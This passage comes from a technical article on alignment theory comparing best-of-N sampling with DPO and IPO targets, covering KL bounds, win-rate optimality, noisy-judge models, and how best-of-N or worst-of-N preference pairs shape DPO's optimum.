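This is 0.19 for N = 2, 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. For large N, each doubling adds about 0.69, so best-of-N moves away from the reference model slowly relative to the computation it uses.

Earlier papers, including *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound when the set of responses is finite. This follows from the picture of segments on a line, where the formula gives the KL divergence between the largest of N uniform numbers and a single uniform number. The response depends only on which segment the number fell in, not on its position within that segment, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence.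 Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the same principle to extend the bound to a wider family of divergences.

In the four-response example, the exact KL divergence is 0.17 for N = 2 and 0.59 for N = 4, a little below the formula's values. The gap widens as N grows, because the exact divergence cannot exceed log 4 (about 1.39), its value when the answer is always D, while the formula reaches 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing.

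How much this matters for a real model depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two draws from the reference model are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005. The error can be much larger for prompts with an obvious short answer. When Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B model on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already had a large error at around N = 20. They propose an estimator that also uses the reference model's probability of the returned response, and it followed the exact value closely in their tests.

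Because of this error, studies that plotted best-of-N's win rate against the formula overstated how far it had moved from the reference model, which made it look slightly worse than it is.

### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

Win rate and KL divergence together allow a fair comparison between policies. Gui and colleagues ask which policy has the highest win rate among all those with a given KL divergence from the reference model. In the continuous case, a policy's win rate is its average quantile, so this is the KL-regularised objective with u itself as the reward. The solution is again an exponential tilt:

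π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(c·u) · c/(e^c − 1)

The constant c sets the size of the change and plays the part of 1/β. The policy's win rate is

1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

and its KL divergence is c times the win rate, minus log( (e^c − 1)/c ). This is the policy that IPO aims for when the judge is noiseless and the opponents come from the reference model.

Best-of-N uses log u where the optimal policy uses u, and so can't be exactly optimal. To see how much it loses, one can choose c to give both policies the same KL divergence:

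| N | KL divergence | Best-of-N win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The loss is largest at N = 2, where it is just under one percentage point, and Gui and colleagues call best-of-N "essentially optimal". The loss is small for large N because almost all winners then have quantiles u close to 1, where log u and u − 1 are nearly equal.

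Other reasonable selection rules do noticeably worse. Beirami and colleagues analyse one that keeps drawing until a response passes a fixed threshold, which treats a response that barely passes the same as the best one. With the threshold set to give a KL divergence of 0.64, its win rate is 73.5%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4.

Policies with nearly equal win rates can still give the best and worst responses different probabilities. At N = 2, the optimal tilt (c = 2.29) cuts the probability of the worst responses to about a quarter of its original value and multiplies that of the best by 2.5. Best-of-2 almost never returns the worst responses, but it only doubles the probability of the best. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding terrible answers might well prefer best-of-2, despite its slightly lower win rate.

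Making the number of draws random allows exact sampling from the optimal policy. If the number of draws n follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, with zero excluded, then averaging n·u^(n−1) over n gives c·exp(c·u)/(e^c − 1). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a method of this kind, Best-of-Poisson, and finds it nearly indistinguishable from the optimal tilt. For most purposes, the improvement over a fixed N is too small to matter.

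### What the optimality result assumes

The theorem assumes that rewards are continuous, with no ties. Having only a few possible responses makes best-of-N only slightly worse than optimal by itself. In the four-response example, best-of-2 has a win rate of 65.6%, compared with 66.2% for the best policy with the same KL divergence.

Ties between different responses are more common in practice. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of programs graded by the share of tests they pass, where the continuous solution is only an approximation. Suppose a program either passes or fails, and the reference model passes 20% of the time. Best-of-4 then passes 59% of the time. If it breaks ties at random, its KL divergence is 0.36, well below the 0.64 from the formula, even though each individual program may be extremely rare. The resulting distribution is also exactly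 optimal, because the only remaining choice is how much probability to move from failing programs to passing ones.

Amini and colleagues suggest breaking ties by a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, which makes the formula for π_BoN valid again. But this raises the KL divergence to about 0.64, and the additional 0.27 comes entirely from favouring programs later in the alphabet, which has no benefit.

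The theorem also assumes that the ranking used to select responses is the same one used to decide which response wins. Its goal is to maximise the win rate, which Gui and colleagues accept is the wrong goal when rewards have a meaningful scale, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

For expected reward, the evidence is less general. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N and the best policy for expected reward become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In randomly generated examples with more than 1,000 responses, the KL divergence between the two policies never exceeded 0.01 for N up to 1,000. But random examples are unlikely to contain extreme outliers. If D's reward is 30 and the other rewards stay the same, the best policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-4 gives D a probability of about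 0.77 and divides the remaining probability almost evenly among the others, so A gets about 0.07, compared with 0.004 under best-of-4.

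## The assumptions under which the two targets coincide

DPO and best-of-N both reweight the reference model, so we can compare their targets by their log-weights. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, DPO's target gives each response a log-weight of r/β, while best-of-N's gives it (N − 1) · log u. If the two differ only by a constant, the policies are identical, because normalising the probabilities removes the constant. This happens exactly for one distribution of rewards. The targets also coincide in the limit of many samples if the judge picks the winner with the noise that Bradley-Terry assumes.

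### The reward distribution that makes them equal

The top response has u = 1 and log u = 0, so the constant has to be the maximum reward divided by β. Setting the log-weights equal then gives

r_max − r(y) = β(N − 1) · (−log u)

The left side is the gap between a response's reward and the maximum. If every response is rare, the quantile u of a reference sample is uniform between 0 and 1. Then −log u exceeds t when u is below e^(−t), which happens with probability e^(−t). So −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the gap must follow one with mean β(N − 1). Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that for N ≥ 2 and rewards without ties this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

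With β = 0.1 and N = 16, for example, the mean gap from the maximum must be 1.5. Half of the reference model's responses would then lie within 1.04 of the maximum, and one in twenty would lie more than 4.5 below it. The model would usually answer such a prompt about as well as it can and occasionally get it badly wrong. A hard prompt with a few answers far better than the rest would not meet the condition. If the condition holds for one N, it holds for every N, with β equal to the mean gap divided by N − 1.

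The condition assumes a different judge for each method. DPO learns the sizes of the rewards from noisy Bradley-Terry labels, while best-of-N ranks samples by the same rewards without noise. This combination is realistic because a developer might run DPO on human labels and best-of-N with a reward model fitted to those labels.

With a finite set of responses, the log-quantile reward makes the two policies only approximately equal. For d equally likely responses, Balasundaram and Rameshwar calculate that the KL divergence between the policies is about N/(8(N − 2)d²) when N ≥ 4 and d is large. With N = 4 and 100 responses, it is only about 0.000025. The shape of the reward distribution affects the divergence far more than the number of responses does.

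In the four-response example, DPO's target at β = 1 is fairly close to best-of-4:

| Target | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, D's reward 3 or 10 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| DPO, β = 1, D's reward 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| DPO, β = 1, D's reward 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 |

Raising D's reward changes only DPO's target. For the two targets to agree exactly at β = 1, the rewards would have to be 0, 2.71, 4.17 and 5.16. Such rewards always exist, because every policy that gives each response a nonzero probability is the DPO target for some reward. The steps between these rewards shrink towards the top (2.71, 1.47, 0.99), as the exponential condition requires, whereas the steps in the original example are all 1.

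### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose instead that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An exponential tilt moves the whole distribution up by 1/β and leaves its width unchanged. Best-of-N moves it up and also narrows it. Choosing β = 0.89 gives the tilt the same KL divergence from the reference model as best-of-4, and the two policies then compare as follows:

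| | Best-of-4 | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Mean reward | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Win rate | 80% | 79% |
| Change in probability at the 99.9th percentile | 4 times as likely | 17 times as likely |
| Change in probability at the 0.1th percentile | 250 million times less likely | about 60 times less likely |

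The two policies have similar averages but treat rare responses very differently. A developer who worries about the worst answer in a thousand would care much more about the last row than about a tenth of a point of mean reward.

### A judge with Bradley-Terry noise

So far we have assumed that the judge picking the best of N makes no errors. Suppose instead that this judge is noisy in the same way as the one labelling DPO's pairs.

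Bradley-Terry choices arise, as Sun and colleagues point out, when an annotator's biases towards the two responses are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail). The same judge can choose among N candidates by adding a separate Gumbel error to each reward and picking the highest total. To find the probabilities, it helps to picture each candidate as an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, at a rate of e^r. The negative logarithm of the waiting time is then exactly r plus a Gumbel error, so the candidate with the highest noisy score is the one whose clock rings first. A clock with twice the rate is twice as likely to ring first, and therefore

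P(the judge picks y_i) = exp(r(y_i)) / ( exp(r(y_1)) + … + exp(r(y_N)) )

This is softmax choice, and statisticians call the corresponding model of full rankings the Plackett-Luce model. With two candidates it reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

Verdun and colleagues study this procedure in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), with a temperature λ that divides the rewards. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very high one gives the reference model. They show that the probability of returning y is

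π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) · (average of 1/M)

where M is the mean of exp(r/λ) over y and N − 1 other draws from the reference model. As N grows, M settles at the reference model's own average of exp(r/λ), which is the Z in DPO's formula. The limit is therefore π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, DPO's target with β = λ. It requires Z to be finite, which is automatic when the rewards have an upper limit but can fail if very high rewards are too common.

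The labelling judge has λ = 1, so letting that judge choose among more and more samples leads to DPO's target at β = 1. A noiseless judge instead pushes all the probability onto the top response. The probability of returning D in the example shows the difference:

| N | Noiseless judge | Bradley-Terry judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
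| Limit | 1 | 0.64 |

With the noisy judge, additional samples stop helping because they also include more weak responses, any of which the judge may overrate by chance. Developers often run DPO with β well below 1. At β = 0.1, its target is the one that a judge with errors a tenth as large would lead to. DPO can aim for this target using the noisy judge's labels because it averages over many of them to estimate the rewards and then sharpens the result, whereas a single noisy choice among N candidates cannot be sharpened afterwards.

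The N = 2 row describes ordinary preference data. When a Bradley-Terry judge compares two draws from the reference model, the winners follow a soft best-of-2 distribution, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.38 for A, B, C and D (keeping pairs of identical responses). A model trained only to imitate the preferred responses would learn this distribution. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this training step when the original reference model is unavailable, so the substitute reference already gives better responses more probability before DPO begins.

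### How many samples the limit needs

Verdun and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from DPO's target to soft best-of-N is at most

log( 1 + V/N )

where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the reference model divided by the square of its mean. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and they show that no faster rate holds in general. In the four-response example, V is 0.92 at λ = 1, and 16 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.06.

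Lower temperatures require many more samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees a divergence of 0.01 with 28 samples at λ = 1, but the same guarantee takes about 550,000 at λ = 0.1. These numbers are sufficient for any such reward, and a particular case may need far fewer. The number grows because the target concentrates on the best responses at low temperatures, and a sampler cannot return a response it has not drawn.

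The theorem gives little information about ordinary best-of-N, which is the zero-temperature limit of soft best-of-N. Verdun and colleagues give an example with three responses, with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-N stays clearly below the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence until N reaches about 50. Soft best-of-N can get close to it at smaller N, because one can adjust the temperature as well as N.

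Researchers also use this kind of reweighting to study the KL-regularised optimum without training a policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts with 8,192 equally weighted responses per prompt and reweights them by the exponential of a learned reward. It can then compute the expected reward and KL divergence exactly on each pool. A pool of that size cannot represent a KL divergence above log 8,192, or about 9, so it would be a poor substitute for a policy with a larger divergence.

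### Identity preference optimisation and the win rate

IPO offers a more direct link to best-of-N than DPO does, because it rewards the probability of winning. When the opponents come from the reference model, as in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), the average of this reward over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate, so IPO's objective becomes

(win rate against the reference model) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

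If the judge is noiseless and ties are negligible, the optimum weights each response by exp(u/β). This is the win-rate-optimal tilt of Gui and colleagues with c = 1/β. IPO reaches it from preference pairs without estimating quantiles.

Best-of-N is nearly optimal by the same measure, so IPO's target is close to best-of-N for a suitable β. Matching the KL divergences gives β = 0.44 for N = 2 and 0.20 for N = 4, and for larger N the matching β is close to 1/(N + 1). For example, IPO's target with β = 0.1 has a win rate of 90.0% and a KL divergence of 1.30, compared with 90.0% and 1.31 for best-of-9. In the four-response example, IPO with β = 0.2 gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.06, 0.21 and 0.72, close to those of best-of-4.

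The remaining difference is again in how the two targets weight weak responses. Under IPO with β = 0.1, moving from the 10th percentile to the median multiplies a response's weight by e^4, about 55, and so does moving from the median to the 90th percentile. Under best-of-9, the first move multiplies the weight by about 390,000 and the second by about 110.

For the two targets to match, both responses in each pair must be independent draws from the reference model, because IPO's target changes with the source of the pairs, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* emphasises. A noisy judge also changes IPO's target, because IPO then maximises the probability of winning that judge's comparisons, which depends on the sizes of the reward gaps and not only on their order.

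### Long responses

The two targets can also agree as responses grow long. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang and colleagues assume that the reference model draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of fixed scores, one per token. If the number of samples grows as N = exp(mδ), where δ is the allowed KL divergence per token, then the KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimal exponential tilt, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

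The proof starts from the fact that best-of-N has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most log N, or mδ, which is the full KL divergence allowed for the exponential tilt. Next, the winning response contains each token about as often as a response sampled from the tilt would, so the rewards per token agree in the limit. The last step uses a general lemma. If a policy stays within the same KL allowance as the optimum and its expected reward is lower by ε, then its KL divergence from the optimum is at most ε/β. This lemma doesn't depend on the assumptions about tokens, and it implies that policies within the allowance that have nearly the best possible reward must resemble the exponential tilt on average.

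The agreement is already visible in sequences as short as 10 tokens. With three possible tokens and N of about 3, the winners' average token frequencies nearly matched those of the tilt. The full distributions still differ, because tokens are independent under the tilt but not under best-of-N. In an example with two-token sequences and N = 2, the highest-scoring token appears in each position with probability 0.33. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both 11% of the time, but under best-of-2 the figure is only 8%.

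Tokens in language are not independent, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The reward must still be a sum of local scores, which could describe a penalty for repeated words but hardly a judgement that a long argument reaches the wrong conclusion.

The number of samples needed is the larger limitation, because it grows exponentially with the length of the response. At δ = 0.1, a 500-token response would need e^50 samples. Verdun and colleagues find the same growth for soft best-of-N applied to whole responses. Selecting token by token avoids this growth when rewards are additive, but requires a score at every token.

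If N stays fixed while responses get longer, the divergence per token vanishes simply because neither policy can differ much from the reference model on a typical token. The divergence between the complete responses need not vanish. A sum of many independent token scores is approximately normal, so for N = 4 the comparison approaches the earlier one with normal rewards. In that comparison, the tilt's mean reward was higher by 0.10 at β = 0.89, which corresponds to a total KL divergence of about 0.11, however long the response.

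The exponential condition may explain why Yang and colleagues found near-perfect agreement in their randomly generated examples, which had no sequence structure. Their rewards are logarithms of a randomly generated probability distribution, and a common way to generate one is to draw uniform random numbers and rescale them. The logarithm of a uniform number has exactly the exponential gap that makes the two policies coincide. If they generated the distribution this way, the examples were unusually favourable, and the agreement is weak evidence that the policies would agree under other rewards.

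### Where the links break

Best-of-N needs a ranking of responses, which cyclic preferences rule out, so a set of draws that contains a whole cycle may have no top response. Best-of-2 remains well defined because comparing two candidates still gives a winner. IPO's target is also well defined, because a response has some probability of winning whether or not the preferences are consistent. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as an advantage of IPO.

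When annotators' tastes differ, a Bradley-Terry model can fit their pairwise choices perfectly and still mispredict their choices from larger sets. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses. Half of the annotators give them rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 2 and 4. Each annotator follows Bradley-Terry, with independent errors. Across the population, every pair splits 50–50, so a Bradley-Terry model with equal rewards fits the pairs perfectly, and DPO leaves the reference model unchanged. But if a randomly chosen annotator picks from all three responses, the first and third are each chosen 44% of the time and the second, the compromise, only 12%. Soft best-of-N gives the same probabilities in the limit of many samples. Gumbel errors that are independent across responses cannot describe this population, because an annotator who likes the first response predictably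 dislikes the third.

The result also depends on how the judge picks the winner among N candidates. Many judges can only compare two responses at a time, and a knockout tournament of Bradley-Terry comparisons gives different probabilities from softmax choice. In the four-response example, D wins a tournament of 4 candidates with probability 0.54 and one of 16 with probability 0.80, compared with 0.51 and 0.61 under softmax choice. Because each round adds fresh comparisons, D's probability of winning the tournament passes DPO's target of 0.64 and approaches 1 as N grows, even though the judge is noisy.

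Arranging the same comparisons differently has the opposite result. Suppose the current champion faces one new draw from the reference model at a time, and the winner stays on. After many rounds, D replaces C as champion as often as C replaces D. If the reference model draws all responses with equal probability, D must then be champion e times as often as C, because D wins e times as many of their contests. The same holds for every other pair, with a ratio of e raised to the pair's reward gap, so the champion's distribution settles at DPO's target for β = 1.

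## What a DPO loss learns from best-of-N and worst-of-N samples

The comparisons so far assume that a Bradley-Terry judge labels DPO's pairs. Developers often build the pairs with best-of-N sampling instead, recording the winner as preferred and a weaker response as rejected. DPO's optimum then depends on where the rejected response comes from. If it is a separate draw from the reference model, the optimum of DPO with β = 1 is exactly the best-of-N distribution. If it comes from the same N draws as the winner, as is usual, the loss has no finite optimum.

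### Independent pairs

Pukdee and colleagues analyse best-of-N preference data with a result from an earlier paper of theirs, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Write p₊(y) for the probability that the preferred response in a pair is y, and p₋(y) for the probability that the rejected one is. Suppose that, for each prompt, the two responses are independent draws from these distributions. Among the pairs that contain both y and y′, the share in which y is the preferred one is

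p₊(y)·p₋(y′) / ( p₊(y)·p₋(y′) + p₊(y′)·p₋(y) )

Dividing top and bottom by p₋(y)·p₋(y′) turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward

r(y) = log( p₊(y) / p₋(y) )

The data therefore fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, even if no judge compared the two responses. The reward measures how much more often a response appears among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones, which may have nothing to do with quality. If the preferred responses came from a model that uses more bullet points, the reward would favour bullet points. Statisticians use the same ratio in noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell samples of that distribution from noise.

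Conversely, if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, some dataset of independent pairs has the same preference probabilities, but the actual data need not consist of independent pairs. In ordinary DPO data, for example, a Bradley-Terry judge compares two draws from the reference model, so whether a response is preferred depends on the other response, and the preferred and rejected responses are not independent. To get independent pairs with the same preference probabilities, one can draw the rejected responses from the reference model and the preferred responses from π_ref(y)·exp(r(y))/Z, which is DPO's target at β = 1.

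The Bradley-Terry model can also fail when the two responses in a pair are dependent, for example when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Minimising the loss then gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real preference probabilities in KL divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, the predicted probabilities were wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average when Bradley-Terry held and by 6.6 points when it did not.

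### A best-of-N winner against a reference sample

In the simplest design that Pukdee and colleagues study, the preferred response is the best of N draws and the rejected one is a further, independent draw from the reference model. The reward is then

r(y) = log( π_BoN(y) / π_ref(y) )

The reward that the DPO loss learns provably ranks all responses in the same order as the judge. When every response is rare, this reward equals (N − 1)·log u plus a constant, where u is the response's quantile in the judge's ranking. This is the log-quantile reward that best-of-N sampling maximises.

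In the four-response example with N = 2, the preferred response is D with probability 7/16 and A with probability 1/16. The rejected response is D or A with probability 1/4 each. The pair "D over A" therefore has probability 7/64, and "A over D" has probability 1/64. "A over D" occurs when the first two draws are both A and the extra draw is D. D is preferred in seven of every eight pairs that contain both responses, so the reward gap between them is log 7, or 1.95.

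The reversed pairs that keep the reward gap finite come from independent sampling, not from mistakes by the judge, which never compared A with D in those pairs. With continuous quantiles, best-of-N has a win rate of N/(N + 1), so 1/(N + 1) of all pairs are reversed.

### From the reward to DPO's optimum

Pukdee and colleagues stop at the reward and do not carry the result over to DPO. The missing step is short. DPO fits its implicit reward to the pairs as one would fit any other reward, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted model

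β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = log( π_BoN(y)/π_ref(y) ) + constant

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_BoN(y)/π_ref(y) )^(1/β)

At β = 1, the reference model cancels and π is exactly π_BoN, so DPO performs best-of-N distillation without estimating a quantile. This holds even if the set of responses is finite, responses tie, or the judge makes mistakes. If the judge makes mistakes, DPO reproduces the distribution of that judge's winners.

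*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) contains a more general form of this calculation. It introduced SPIN, a method that takes the preferred response from a set of example answers and the rejected one from the current model. For a logistic loss, the paper's theorem gives the formula above, with the distribution of example answers in place of π_BoN. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) describes each round of SPIN as minimising the DPO loss, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) classes SPIN as imitation learning. Training with a DPO loss can therefore make a model imitate whatever distribution supplies the preferred responses.

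SPIN also gives some evidence that real models can learn from independent pairs. One round of training on 50,000 prompts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks by 2.66%, and a second round added 1.32%. The first round roughly matched the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The example answers came from dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, without best-of-N selection, so the experiment tests the loss but not best-of-N distillation.

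The exact match at β = 1 requires that the rejected responses come from the reference model. If they come from another model with distribution p₋, the target is proportional to π_BoN(y)·π_ref(y)/p₋(y), and any response that model rarely writes gains probability regardless of its quality. SPIN's official code departs from the theory in this way because it draws the rejected responses from an even mix of the last two policies, as *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* points out.

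### A smaller β aims at a larger N

For other values of β, the continuous case is again the simplest. The ratio π_BoN/π_ref is N·u^(N−1), and raising it to the power 1/β gives a weight of u^((N−1)/β). This is the weight for best-of-N′, where

N′ = 1 + (N − 1)/β

| N used to build the data | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | best-of-2 | best-of-3 | best-of-11 |
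| 4 | best-of-4 | best-of-7 | best-of-31 |
| 8 | best-of-8 | best-of-15 | best-of-71 |
| 16 | best-of-16 | best-of-31 | best-of-151 |

With only four responses, the formula is a close approximation. For N = 2 and β = 0.5, DPO's target gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.01, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.58, while best-of-3 gives 0.02, 0.11, 0.30 and 0.58.

A developer who builds pairs with N = 8 and keeps the common default of β = 0.1 is therefore training toward a target far beyond best-of-8. The target has a win rate of 98.6% and a KL divergence from the reference model of 3.28, compared with 88.9% and 1.20 for best-of-8. At β = 0.1, pairs built with N = 2 are enough to target roughly best-of-11.

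Reaching such a target depends on very fine distinctions. In the N = 8 data, a response at the very top beats one at the 98th percentile in only 53.5% of the pairs that contain both. Best-of-71 multiplies the ratio of the top response's probability to the other's by 4.1, compared with the reference model. To match this, DPO has to detect the slight imbalance in the pairs and multiply its log-odds by ten, which also multiplies any error in the estimate by ten. Excellent responses may also be missing from the data, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the loss then contains no direct signal to make them more likely.

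Repeating the procedure can make the overshoot worse. SPIN uses the latest policy both as the reference model and as the source of rejected responses, and keeps the same example answers. If each round minimises the loss exactly, it multiplies the log-ratio between the policy and the distribution of example answers by 1 − 1/β, apart from a constant. The log-ratio shrinks only if β is above 0.5. At β = 0.1 the factor is −9, so the policy would overshoot in alternating directions, by more each round. Real training stops well short of the exact minimum, but the SPIN paper recommends a larger β for more stable training as the policy gets close to the example answers.

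### Worst-of-N responses as negatives

Many developers prefer a clearly bad response as the rejected one. If no two responses have the same reward, worst-of-N sampling returns y with probability

π_WoN(y) = (1 − F⁻(y))^N − (1 − F(y))^N

This is the best-of-N formula with the ranking turned upside down. When every response is rare, it becomes N·(1 − u)^(N−1)·π_ref(y). If the preferred response is the best of N draws and the rejected response is the worst of N other draws, the pairs are still independent and the reward is log(π_BoN/π_WoN). Inserting DPO's implicit reward gives each response the weight

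( u/(1 − u) )^((N−1)/β)

This weight goes to infinity as u approaches 1, and the weights have a finite total only if β is larger than N − 1. That requires β above 1 at N = 2 and above 7 at N = 8, but developers typically use values well below 1. At those values of β, the target does not exist if the quantiles are continuous.

A real model has a finite number of possible responses, so a target always exists, but it can be extreme. Suppose there are a million equally likely responses and N = 2. With worst-of-2 negatives, DPO's target gives the best response a probability of about 14% at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. With negatives from the reference model and β = 0.1, the best response would be at most 11 times as likely as it is under that model, which is a probability of about one in 90,000.

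A model could not learn from any finite dataset which of a million responses is best, so training would fall far short of this target, and β would no longer determine the result.

The trouble comes from the worst-of-N negatives and not from combining them with best-of-N winners. If the preferred response is an ordinary sample from the reference model and the rejected one is the worst of N, the weight is (1 − u)^(−(N−1)/β), which has a finite total under the same condition. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works this case backwards. It fixes the preferred responses as reference samples, picks a target policy π\*, and shows that the rejected responses must then follow a distribution proportional to

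π_ref(y) · ( π_ref(y)/π\*(y) )^β

If the target is the best-of-2 distribution and β = 0.1, the rejected responses need to be only slightly worse than average. A response at the 1st percentile should appear among them about 1.6 times as often as one at the very top. Worst-of-2 sampling favours bad responses far more strongly, so it leads to an extreme target.

### Pairs from a single set of draws

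In real datasets, the chosen and rejected responses usually come from the same N draws. The rejected one is either the worst of them or a random one of the other N − 1. Drawing the rejected response separately takes an additional generation and produces some pairs in which it scores higher than the chosen one, which look like errors.

When the best and worst responses come from the same N draws, the preferred response always has the higher reward. There are then no reversed pairs, and D beats A whenever the two are paired. As with any noise-free labels, the reward gaps have no finite optimum, and in the limit DPO gives a policy that always produces the top response, whatever β and N are. The formulas for independent pairs do not apply. More generally, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* shows that DPO's optimum usually has no closed form and can only be described by the condition it satisfies.

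The difference comes entirely from how the responses are paired. If a developer takes the best and worst responses from each of two sets of N draws for the same prompt, then swaps the two worst responses, the dataset keeps the same texts with the same preferred and rejected labels, but the two responses in each pair become independent. In the four-response example with N = 2, C would then be preferred in 19% of the pairs containing C and D, and the gap between C and D would have a finite optimum.

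For larger N, swapping would hardly matter. With continuous quantiles, the worst of one set of 8 beats the best of another in only one of every 12,870 pairs on average. A dataset of ten thousand pairs would probably contain at most one reversed pair, and a flexible model could fit nearly all of the dataset with ever-growing gaps. With independent reference samples as negatives, one pair in nine is reversed at N = 8, which is enough to limit the gaps, provided the model cannot memorise each pair.

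### Bounds for restricted rewards

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the shared and independent designs lead to similar rewards when the reward functions come from a convex class fixed in advance, with values between −B and B. They compare the best reward in the class for each design by the average squared difference between the two rewards' margins, where a margin is the gap in reward between two responses. When the rejected response is a random one of the other draws, this difference is at most a constant divided by N − 1. When it is the worst of the draws, the bound falls geometrically, as a constant times ρ^N with ρ below 1.

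The geometric bound shrinks quickly only if the single best and single worst responses are both fairly likely. The ρ in the proof is one minus the smaller of their two probabilities. In the four-response example, ρ is 0.75, and 16 draws reduce ρ^N to 0.01. With a million equally likely responses, ρ is 0.999999 and ρ^16 is still 0.99998. In the continuous case, the dependence between the best and worst of N draws shrinks only in proportion to 1/N, as it does for random negatives.

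The constants are also large. With rewards between −5 and 5, the constant for random negatives is more than a million, and the bound is no better than the trivial one until N is in the thousands.

The cap on the reward is a limitation that matters more for DPO, because the unrestricted reward for independent pairs soon exceeds any fixed cap as N grows. In the four-response example with N = 16 and reference samples as negatives, the gap between D and A is 22, while a cap of 5 allows at most 10. For large N, the theorems therefore compare two rewards that are both limited by the cap. They support the claim that shared pairs lead to roughly the right ranking, but they don't show that DPO on such pairs approximates best-of-N distillation, which depends on the sizes of the gaps.

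### Margin and connectivity

With limited data, N affects how easily a model learns the ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* identifies two quantities that affect this, and best-of-N sampling increases one and decreases the other.

The first is the margin. A learned reward orders two responses correctly as long as its error on the gap between them is smaller than the true gap, so wide margins tolerate more error. For best-of-N winners paired with reference samples, Pukdee and colleagues show that the margin between y and y′ is

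N · log( F(y)/F(y′) ) + a term that stays bounded as N grows

Doubling N therefore roughly doubles every margin once N is large. The margin also grows with the share of the reference model's responses that rank between the two responses, called the between mass. Because of the logarithm, the margin also depends on where the two responses rank. Moving from the 5th percentile to the 15th adds 1.1·N, while moving from the 90th to the 100th adds only 0.1·N.

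The second quantity, connectivity, describes how well the training pairs cover the comparisons that matter later. Take any two reward functions f and g that the model could express, and measure how much their margins differ on average:

connectivity = the smallest possible value of (average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs)

Here Δf is the margin under f. If the value is close to zero, two rewards can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree widely on the test pairs, so the training data isn't enough to distinguish them.

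A larger N lowers connectivity because the same few responses keep appearing. For best-and-worst pairs from the four-response model, leaving out pairs of identical responses, the shares are:

| N | Pairs that compare D with A | Pairs that compare B with C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 44% | 6% |
| 16 | 98% | 0.0015% |

With N = 16, a model would need about 65,000 pairs to get one direct comparison of B with C. Drawing negatives from the reference model keeps the pairs more varied, since D is still paired equally often with A, B and C as N grows.

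For reference negatives, Pukdee and colleagues prove a lower bound on connectivity that shrinks exponentially in N, but their upper bound contains a term that does not shrink. The theorem therefore does not establish their description of connectivity as exponentially small in N. This agrees with the example, where comparisons with D still link all four responses.

Combining the two quantities, they show that the error term in their accuracy bound is proportional to 1/(N² · connectivity). With little data, this term is large, so wider margins help a lot. With plenty of data, it is already small, and the lost comparisons can hurt accuracy more than the wider margins help. They conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the main expense.

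### Experiments with reward models

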